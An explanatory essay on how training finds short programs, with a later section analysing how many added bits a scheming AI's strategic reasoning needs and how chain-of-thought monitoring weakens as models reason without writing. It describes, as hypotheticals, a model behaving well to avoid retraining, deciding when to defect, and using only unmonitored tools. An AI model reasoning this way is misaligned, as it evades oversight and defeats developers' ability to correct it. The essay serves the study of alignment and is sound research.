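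| Initial weights | Training objective | Bits to encode the weights | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction only | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Prediction and short weights | About 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Prediction and short weights | About 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution scores clearly better on the objective, with weights that take about 3,200 times fewer bits. But training from random weights ended far from it, at a network that fitted all the training data but did little better than chance on longer inputs.

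To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to copy its input. The short solution groups the weights around several common values, each with its own narrow bell curve. During training from random weights, the bell curves merged into a single wide one, and the code lost the separate narrow curves that make short descriptions possible. Standard training did not find the short program, even though the program exists, the data were sufficient and the objective preferred it. A different training method might avoid the merging, so the experiment doesn't show that short solutions are out of reach in general.

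### Rewards for final answers

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning on final answers. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training raises the probability of chains that led to correct answers. If each prompt has a single correct answer, the check gives the learner no more information than the answer itself would. Joshi and colleagues' hardness theorem therefore applies here too, unless the initial weights already contain information about the target. When reinforcement learning works quickly, it relies on such information or on helpful structure in the task.

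Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out what kind of structure helps. Their model already has a set of skills and has to choose one at each of S steps. For each choice, they define a ratio:

(chance of a correct answer if the model makes this choice) / (chance of a correct answer if it doesn't)

On average, training makes a choice more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the correct choice always has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong one has a ratio below 1, training finds the correct chain in a number of rounds proportional to (1 + 1/α) × S², ignoring a logarithmic factor. A chain ten times as long therefore takes about a hundred times as many rounds to find.

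The size of α depends on the task. If each mistake only halves the chance of a correct answer, because the model can sometimes recover, then α is at least 1 for chains of any length, and learning is fast. At the other extreme, suppose the model has to compute the parity of a secret subset of d bits by deciding, for each bit, whether to include it. If even one decision is wrong, the answer is correct half the time, the same as guessing. A correct decision about one bit therefore helps only if the other d − 1 decisions are also correct. With random initial choices, this happens once in 2^(d−1) attempts, so α is 1/2^(d−1), or about one in 560 trillion for 50 bits.

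Training can also settle on the wrong chain. In Barzilai and colleagues' example, the prompt is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more tokens. The checker always accepts 1 1, but it accepts 2 2 only if the prompt is 1. Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. If its first token is 1, its chance of success is p, because the second token must also be 1. If its first token is 2, the chance is (1 − p)/2. Starting with 1 is therefore better only if p is above 1/3. A model whose p starts above 1/3 learns to write 1 1 and is always correct, while one whose p starts below 1/3 learns to write 2 2 and is correct half the time.

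Language models use the same weights at every step, an important feature that the analysis leaves out. In Barzilai and colleagues' model, each step has its own parameters for choosing a skill, so what the model learns at one step doesn't carry over to the next. With shared weights, success on a short problem could teach the model a rule that it also needs for long ones.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that this can happen. In their task, the prompt lists the links of two chains of n points, in any order, followed by one of the points. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains it. If TC0 differs from NC1, as is usually assumed, no transformer of fixed depth can answer directly for every n, but a single-layer transformer can do the task by writing one point at a time.

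The transformer is at first slightly more likely to move forwards along a chain than backwards, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain. Its reward depends only on the last point it outputs. If a fixed share of the training problems start within a few steps of the end, training makes every step a forward step with probability as close to 1 as desired, in time proportional to n². The model then also solves problems that start much further from the end. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of n steps from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

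This is because the model is equally likely to finish on either chain after a jump, so the reward is informative about the value of moving forwards only in runs without jumps. Early in training, such runs are common when the end is near and exponentially rare when it is far away.

In this setting, training leads to the direct route even though the reward doesn't favour short chains. A model that moved back and forth before reaching the right end would score just as well. But the proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer with linear attention, whose vocabulary has a separate token for every possible link, so the network grows with n.

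Ran-Milo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on systems of arithmetic equations:

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on problems of difficulty 1 to 10 prepared the model for difficulty 15 much better than training on difficulty 15 itself. Training on only the easiest problems did not work either. In a version where the relevant equations formed a single chain, a language model checked 100 of the trained model's correct solutions and classified 98 as tracing the chain back to a known value and then calculating forwards step by step.

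### What worked examples in text change

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of human text, including worked calculations, proofs, plans and explanations. For some tasks, this text supplies part of the chain of thought that answer-only data leave out. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) showed that even rare examples can be enough.

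In one experiment, transformers were trained from random weights to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples showed the parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples, the models were still no better than chance when they always picked the most probable token. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100 per cent almost immediately, while their responses grew from one token to 50.

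The models had already learned the procedure from the worked examples. When they sampled tokens according to their probabilities, they wrote a full chain about a quarter of the time and got the answer right. They guessed the rest of the time, so their overall accuracy was about 62.5 per cent. When they always chose the most probable token, their accuracy was 50 per cent.

This difference comes from the decision to stop. Let p be the share of worked examples. The response begins with the first bit of the input in a worked example and with the parity in a short one. The parity equals the first bit half the time, so once the model has written the first bit, the odds of continuing versus stopping are p to (1 − p)/2. Continuing is more probable only if p is above 1/3, which is also where Tsilivis and colleagues found the change in their experiments.

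Reinforcement learning quickly raises p above this value. If training keeps only the responses with correct answers, it keeps every full chain but only half of the guesses, so the odds of writing a full chain double in each round. One round takes them from 1:3 to 2:3, which puts p at 40 per cent. If only one example in a thousand were worked, nine rounds would be enough in this idealised calculation.

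Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, for a simplified model, the two stages together take polynomial time unless worked examples are exponentially rare. The proof uses a separate linear rule for each step and a reward that checks the whole chain, but most of the transformer experiments also worked when the reward checked only the answer. Reinforcement learning could fail if it began before the model had learned enough from the worked examples. The researchers found the same general pattern with Llama 3 8B models on mixtures of short and long solutions to maths problems.

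Pretraining can therefore remove much of the search. In Barzilai and colleagues' analysis, the number of rounds can grow with the inverse square of the initial probability of the correct choice at the hardest step. Raising this probability from 0.1 to 10 per cent could cut the rounds by a factor of up to 10,000. They also cite 2025 experiments by Yang Yue and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning improved results when models had only a few attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the original models often did better, which suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

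The sample-size theorems assume that one fixed generator wrote every chain. Human text is very different, because many people wrote it, using different methods and leaving out steps they found obvious. Hanneke and colleagues compare learning mathematics from polished proofs alone with also seeing false starts and abandoned approaches. Most published text is polished, so a model may have to learn on its own how to check its work or go back after a mistake.

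Some newer methods train models to write their own chains using ordinary text, which doesn't need to contain worked steps. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes a chain before predicting a token and receives a reward if the prediction matches the text. In *RLP* (2025), the reward is the increase in the log-probability of the actual token compared with a prediction made without a chain. A partly useful chain can therefore receive some reward, which might help on tasks where completely correct chains are rare at first.

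### Inputs longer than those in training

A model that works on inputs much longer than any in its training data has probably learned a rule it can repeat. If its weights stored a separate procedure for each step, it would have none for the extra steps. Success on longer inputs, known as length generalisation, is therefore evidence that training has found something like the short program, although the weights may still use far more bits than the rule needs. The Sudoku models described earlier passed this test, while Shaw and colleagues' trained parity models did not.

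*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the result of training can depend on the task's algebraic structure. The model is a one-layer transformer with softmax attention and no position encodings. The prompt gives an initial state and a list of actions, and the chain records the state after each action. The paper proves that gradient descent on complete chains of a fixed, short length teaches the model to solve such problems. One example is tracking an object through permutations of five objects, which a transformer of fixed depth probably can't do for every length without a chain. Earlier proofs about training had covered only tasks in TC0.

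The length of problems the model can solve depends on how many actions lead from one state to another. If there is exactly one, the model also solves problems much longer than those it was trained on. This is the case when the state is a number on a clock face and each action moves the hand by a certain amount. If many actions lead from one state to another, the model only solves problems up to a constant factor longer than the training problems. This happens when the state is the position of one object among five and the actions are permutations, because 24 of the 120 permutations move the object from any given position to any other.

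The difference comes from attention. At each step, the model has to find the latest state and the next action among the others in the text. In the clock task, training concentrates nearly all the attention on these two items. In the object task, other actions still get some attention, and as the text grows they accumulate until the model can no longer pick out the right one.

What the chain records may therefore matter. If it recorded the positions of all five objects instead of only one, exactly one permutation would lead from each arrangement to any other, and the task would be of the first kind. The rule would need more bits, because there are 120 arrangements and only five positions, but it should extend to much longer lists.

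Huang and colleagues also proved that the model can learn to handle longer problems by training on its own chains. At each stage, it writes chains for problems twice as long as those it last trained on, then trains on them. This doubles the length it can handle, so ten stages multiply that length by about a thousand, up to a maximum fixed by the size of the setting. In their experiments on the object task, a few stages raised the model's accuracy on long inputs to its level on the clock task. Nobody had to supply longer chains, because at each stage the model was already reliable enough at the next length to produce its own training data.

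## How few bits a strategic computation needs

A model that has learned to reason in writing about mathematics or software can use the same weights to reason about its own situation. This invites an inference about scheming, with five premises:

1. The strategic computation needs more serial steps than a forward pass supplies.
2. It has a short program.
3. The facts it uses are already in the weights or the context.
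4. The machinery for running written reasoning is already there for other tasks.
5. Something in the weights starts the computation.

The conclusion is that the computation adds only a few bits to the weights, however long it runs.

### Bits given the trained model

Weight complexity counts the bits for a whole setting of the weights, but the conclusion is about added bits. Let M be the weights of a trained model. The conditional description length of a computation f is then

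W(f | M) = the length of the shortest codeword z such that changing M as z specifies gives a model that computes f and can still do its other tasks

This is conditional complexity, K(y | x), applied to weights, with the trained model as the information already available.

Carlsmith's figures for a single concept show how much the condition matters. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts, honesty takes up at most about a million parameters. But a schemer needs the concept anyway, so only the bits needed to point to it count. Carlsmith pictures the concepts as entries in a database. A pointer to "pleasure" at location 15 takes 4 bits, and a pointer to "wabi-sabi" (a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty) at location 125,355 takes 17.

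The description of a computation can shrink in the same way. Suppose a user writes, "Before you answer, work out how each possible answer would affect what you are allowed to do next year." This is about 20 tokens, or 340 bits at 17 bits per token. A capable model might respond with 10,000 tokens of planning. Without the model, a description of how to produce that planning would have to cover English grammar, how institutions behave and much else. In a schemer, though, the weights would have to start the computation instead of a prompt.

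The added cost is at most a sum of four parts and a constant:

W(f | M) ≤ program + facts + machinery + trigger + c

For each part, the sum counts only the bits that M lacks. The constant c covers the instructions for putting the parts together, and it depends on the code. The sum does not include running time.

### How many steps a plan needs

Minimax is the standard procedure for planning against an opponent. Suppose a player can choose between two moves. After move A, the opponent chooses whether the player gets 3 points or 8. After move B, the choice is between 5 and 6. The opponent will choose the lower number, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 5, and the player should choose B.

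The two minimums don't depend on each other, so a computer can find both at once. This also works for positions in a larger game tree, which is a diagram of every possible sequence of moves. If the input contains the whole tree, minimax works back from the final outcomes, evaluating all the positions at the same distance from the start together. A tree with two choices per turn and 1,024 outcomes takes ten rounds. If each round took eight layers, an 80-layer model could evaluate the tree without writing a chain of thought.

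The tree of a game that ends in a win or a loss is a logical formula. The player wins if at least one move works, which is an OR, and a move works if it beats every reply, which is an AND. Evaluating such formulas is in NC1. If the number of turns is fixed and only the number of choices per turn grows, the problem is even in AC0, so a single forward pass is enough in principle.

Real strategic problems rarely come with the tree written out. A chess player, for example, has only the rules and the current position. With about 30 legal moves per turn, looking ten moves ahead means considering 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, sequences. Enough processors could examine them all in parallel, so this search is not strictly serial. But a single forward pass can't do nearly that much computation, so the model has to spread the work over many passes.

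Good search methods also make the work more serial. Alpha-beta pruning skips a line of play if earlier results show that it cannot affect the choice of move. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that a search which always tries the best moves first has to examine only about 49 million of the 590 trillion sequences. A chain of thought can easily use earlier results in this way to decide what to examine next.

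Some games need far longer runs. Li and Wang list Sokoban, the warehouse puzzle, among the PSPACE-complete problems. This means a simple translation turns any problem solvable with polynomial memory into a Sokoban puzzle. The rules fit into a few sentences, but there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to place ten boxes on a 400-square board. A chain of thought of polynomial length can solve only problems in P, so it cannot solve every Sokoban puzzle unless P equals PSPACE.

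Writing therefore makes possible the plans that have too many steps for the layers but few enough to fit in the context window. It is unclear how much strategic reasoning falls in this range. In one well-known game, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess. Someone who expects random guesses to average 50 should guess 33. Someone who expects the others to reason this way should guess 22, and so on. Rosemarie Nagel found in 1995 that most people took only one or two of these steps.

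The basic reasoning behind scheming is also short. A bad answer would lead the developer to retrain the model, and retraining would change the model's goal, so the model should give a good answer. A two-step plan like this may fit in one pass, in which case writing it out saves nothing. The plan could still add few bits to the weights, because two successive steps need at most two copies of a procedure. The inference's conclusion would then be true, but not because of chain of thought.

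Working out when to stop behaving well could take much longer. The model might have to compare many possible occasions, estimate the chance of detection for each, and consider how people would respond. The case that written steps provide a saving is strongest for this part of the reasoning.

### What models now solve without writing

The range of problems that models can solve without written steps has grown quickly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests in which models had to solve maths problems without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

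In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model, which is the model before any further training, has lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture also help. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

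draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence from several sources and found the same strong correlation with perplexity. Better prediction of text is a central aim of pretraining, so this ability will probably continue to grow even if no developer aims for it.

These results weaken the premise that strategic computations need more steps than a forward pass supplies, but they don't show by how much, because the time a student takes on a problem doesn't measure how many serial steps it needs. A student might spend half an hour checking one by one cases that a network can check in parallel, and a network may recognise a type of problem and recall a method for it. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes could therefore need only a few dozen serial steps, or fewer.

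The effect on the weights depends on the architecture, because an ordinary transformer may have to store a repeated procedure several times, while a looped transformer stores it once. draganover mentions a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If so, part of the reasoning it doesn't write out already reuses weights, as a chain of thought does.

Two years ago, the limits of a single forward pass looked more reassuring for safety. In *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research*, sevdeawesome (2024) used Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems to argue that language models would have trouble hiding their reasoning. If a model needs written steps to solve hard problems, people can read those steps and look for signs of scheming. The post quotes a commenter who thought that an AI about as good as human alignment researchers might need only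 "a relatively weak forward pass", and that some people would be very bad at scheming if they could not use an inner monologue to do it.

This argument and the inference about bits both depend on the assumption that scheming takes more steps than a forward pass supplies. If that is right, a schemer's reasoning needs few extra weights, but it can be inspected because it is written out. Inspection becomes less reliable as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Unwritten reasoning needs few extra weights only if its steps also share weights.

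### Search procedures and particular facts

A program that plans can be very short. In the early 1980s, David Horne wrote a 672-byte (5,376-bit) chess program for the Sinclair ZX81 home computer. It included a computer opponent and nearly all the rules, though not castling, promotion or en passant. A program that searched much further ahead would hardly need to be longer.

Such a program would take far too long to play well. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, judges positions with the help of a neural network more than ten thousand times the size of Horne's program. A short program with unlimited time wouldn't need the network, because it could search every line of play to the end of the game. The network's bits allow Stockfish to play well in the time available.

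Planning among people has the same trade-off. Li and Wang mention planning as a use for Levin search, but the search would take too long for all but the shortest plans. The relevant program is the shortest one that finishes within the tokens a model can write. This program probably needs good judgement about how people and institutions behave, which takes many bits. A language model gets most of this judgement from pretraining, so the program may be short given M even if it is very long without M.

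No theorem shows that strategic reasoning has a short program, with or without a trained model. Most circuits have no short description, but people can explain a strategy in a few pages, which suggests that many strategies have short descriptions.

If a model faces only a few fixed situations, its weights can store the conclusions instead of a planning procedure. If it has to decide whether to cooperate in ten situations, a table of ten bits is enough. For 10,000 situations with no simple pattern, the table takes 10,000 bits, so a 2,800-bit planning procedure that works out every answer would be shorter. Written reasoning therefore saves bits only if the model has to deal with many situations or with ones it has never seen. In the simplest case, the conclusion is "behave well in training", and an honest model can store the same rule.

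A model can't always work out particular facts by reasoning, as it can with conclusions. Suppose an AI agent has access to 1,000 software tools, and the developer monitors some of them. If the monitored tools follow no pattern, a full list takes 1,000 bits, one for each tool. A plan to use only unmonitored tools needs that list, and reasoning can't shorten it. If the developer instead monitors exactly the tools that send data outside the company, a sentence stating that rule can replace the list.

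We can state the limit more generally. If a model always picks the most probable token, the weights and the prompt determine everything it writes. Any passage x among its first T tokens therefore satisfies

K(x | M, prompt) ≤ 2 log₂ T + c

This is because a program given the positions where x begins and ends can run the model and cut out the passage. For a chain of a million tokens, the two positions take 40 bits. The model cannot write out a patternless list of 1,000 bits that is in neither the weights nor the prompt, except by guessing with a random source, which has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting the whole list right.

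Chess has facts of both kinds. Tables of the correct result for every position with at most seven pieces take up more than 15 terabytes, but a short program can compute them from the rules if it has enough time. The habits of a particular opponent don't follow from the rules, so a player has to observe them or read about them.

A model can also get facts from its context, so its weights only have to contain the facts it can't look up when it needs them. For example, an agent that can read a company's files may find the list of monitored tools there, in which case storing the list takes no bits of weights. This makes the third premise more plausible for agents with wide access to information than for a model that is given only a single question. But an agent has to take actions to look things up, and the developer may record them.

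### Charging for shared machinery

Suppose a model needs a billion bits of weights for written reasoning, including procedures for breaking a problem into parts, keeping track of intermediate results and continuing until there is an answer. If a schemer uses written reasoning, we could count those billion bits among the bits that scheming needs, or leave them out because the model already has them.

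Counting the machinery's bits doesn't change the difference between two models that both contain it. If the machinery takes a billion bits, and a schemer needs 300 more while an honest model needs 280 more, the totals are 1,000,000,300 and 1,000,000,280, and the difference is still 20 bits. Carlsmith takes the same approach to goals, following a 2023 paper by Hubinger and others.

Training that favours simple networks can remove at most the 300 bits that only the schemer uses, because the model needs the shared part for mathematics and programming.

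The bits needed for the machinery should count towards scheming if nothing else uses it. Labelling photographs doesn't require written plans, so a model trained only for that task would need all of the machinery added in order to scheme. The same is true of a language model early in training, before it has learned to reason. The number of bits that scheming adds therefore depends on the order in which abilities appear, even if the final model is the same.

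Sharing can also be incomplete. A procedure for solving equations step by step may help little in predicting how a trainer will react to an answer, and connecting it to such questions could take many more bits. This is less of a problem for language models, because their training text contains negotiations, military histories and novels in which characters deceive each other, and predicting that text well already requires some ability to follow strategic reasoning.

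The weights must also contain something that starts the computation. The theorems don't bound how many bits this takes, because the networks in their proofs run their program on every input.

### Carlsmith on extra reasoning

Carlsmith does not estimate how many extra parameters a schemer's additional reasoning might take, but he finds a need for them especially plausible if the model's pursuit of goals is "messy". In a clean design, one planner serves whatever goal the model has, so a new goal needs no new planner. In a messy one, the reasoning that serves one goal may be scattered through the network and tied to that goal, so a schemer might be able to reuse less of it.

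However, he expects training to reuse many of the parameters that already represent a concept when it makes that concept a goal. He therefore doubts that a model that already has the concepts of pleasure and wabi-sabi needs meaningfully fewer parameters to pursue pleasure than to pursue wabi-sabi. The same argument should apply at least partly to reasoning. If training can turn an existing concept into a goal with few extra parameters, it may also be able to apply an existing way of planning to a new question.

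Written reasoning strengthens this reply. A chain of thought turns extra strategic steps into extra running time, which Carlsmith treats as a separate disadvantage. It also makes sharing easier, because every step passes through text. A model that can continue a written argument about a chess opening can continue one about its own training without a separate connection between the two subjects inside the network. But the reply works only for models that do their strategic reasoning in writing. Carlsmith's section doesn't consider this case, and no published reply to it seems to either.

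The reply also requires a schemer's extra reasoning to add fewer bits than its simpler goal saves, which Carlsmith estimates is at most about 50 bits. The 340-bit request in the earlier example is short compared with any model, but if the extra reasoning added that many bits, the honest model would still be simpler overall. The theorems show that the number of added bits need not grow with the length of the reasoning, but their constants are far too large to show that it is below 50.

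### The same saving for honest goals

Strategic reasoning is as useful for honest goals. A model that helps a company negotiate a contract has to predict the other side's replies. A model whose goal is to keep its developer well informed may have to work out which problems people are likely to overlook and when to report them. These plans can be as long as a schemer's, and writing them out saves as many bits of weights.

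The effect on a comparison therefore depends on the honest alternative. The following table uses made-up but plausible figures: the planning procedure takes 2,800 bits, the schemer's simpler goal saves 50, and a pointer to an existing procedure takes 20. It leaves out whatever starts the computation and any facts or rules that only a schemer needs. Positive numbers mean the schemer takes more bits.

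| Where the planning procedure is | Schemer compared with an honest model that doesn't plan strategically | Schemer compared with an honest model that does |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve copies in successive layers | +33,550 bits | −50 bits |
| One copy, added for this purpose and reused through written steps | +2,750 bits | −50 bits |
| One copy that other tasks already need, plus a pointer | −30 bits | −50 bits |

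If both models plan strategically, written reasoning does not affect the comparison, because it saves both the same number of bits. If the honest model simply does what it is asked, written reasoning removes more than 90 per cent of the schemer's disadvantage, and sharing the procedure with other tasks removes nearly all of the rest. Written reasoning does not give the schemer an advantage in either case, so any advantage the schemer has comes from its simpler goal.

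The −30 in the last row is also very sensitive to assumptions. A rule for when to defect could easily take more than 30 bits, and a different choice of code could easily shift the figure by more than that. An honest model may need rules of its own, such as when to put a user's request above a general instruction, and these would move the figure in the opposite direction to the defection rule.

Whether a difference this small matters depends on how training favours simplicity. Carlsmith is most persuaded by the idea that simpler algorithms leave more parameters free. In that case, a 30-bit difference should have almost no effect in a model with a trillion parameters. But if each extra bit halved the chance that training produces a given network, 30 bits would change the odds by a factor of about a billion.

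Some evidence supports a bias of this second kind. Carlsmith cites 2021 work by Chris Mingard, who found that simple fully connected networks with random weights are more likely to compute functions with compressible outputs. A theoretical result, the Levin bound, limits the probability of a function f to about 2^(−K(f) + c). Carlsmith suspects that this bound is nearly trivial, because any function that is likely under some distribution has a short description under the corresponding code. The bound is also useless for a difference of 30 bits, because the constant c is unknown.

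Such a strong bias would also mean that training would always produce the simplest goal that leads to scheming, even if that goal had no connection with the training task. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that learns to collect gold coins but ends up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, because that is the simplest long-term goal. He is sceptical of this prediction, partly because he expects the goals a model learns to depend on the path that training takes.
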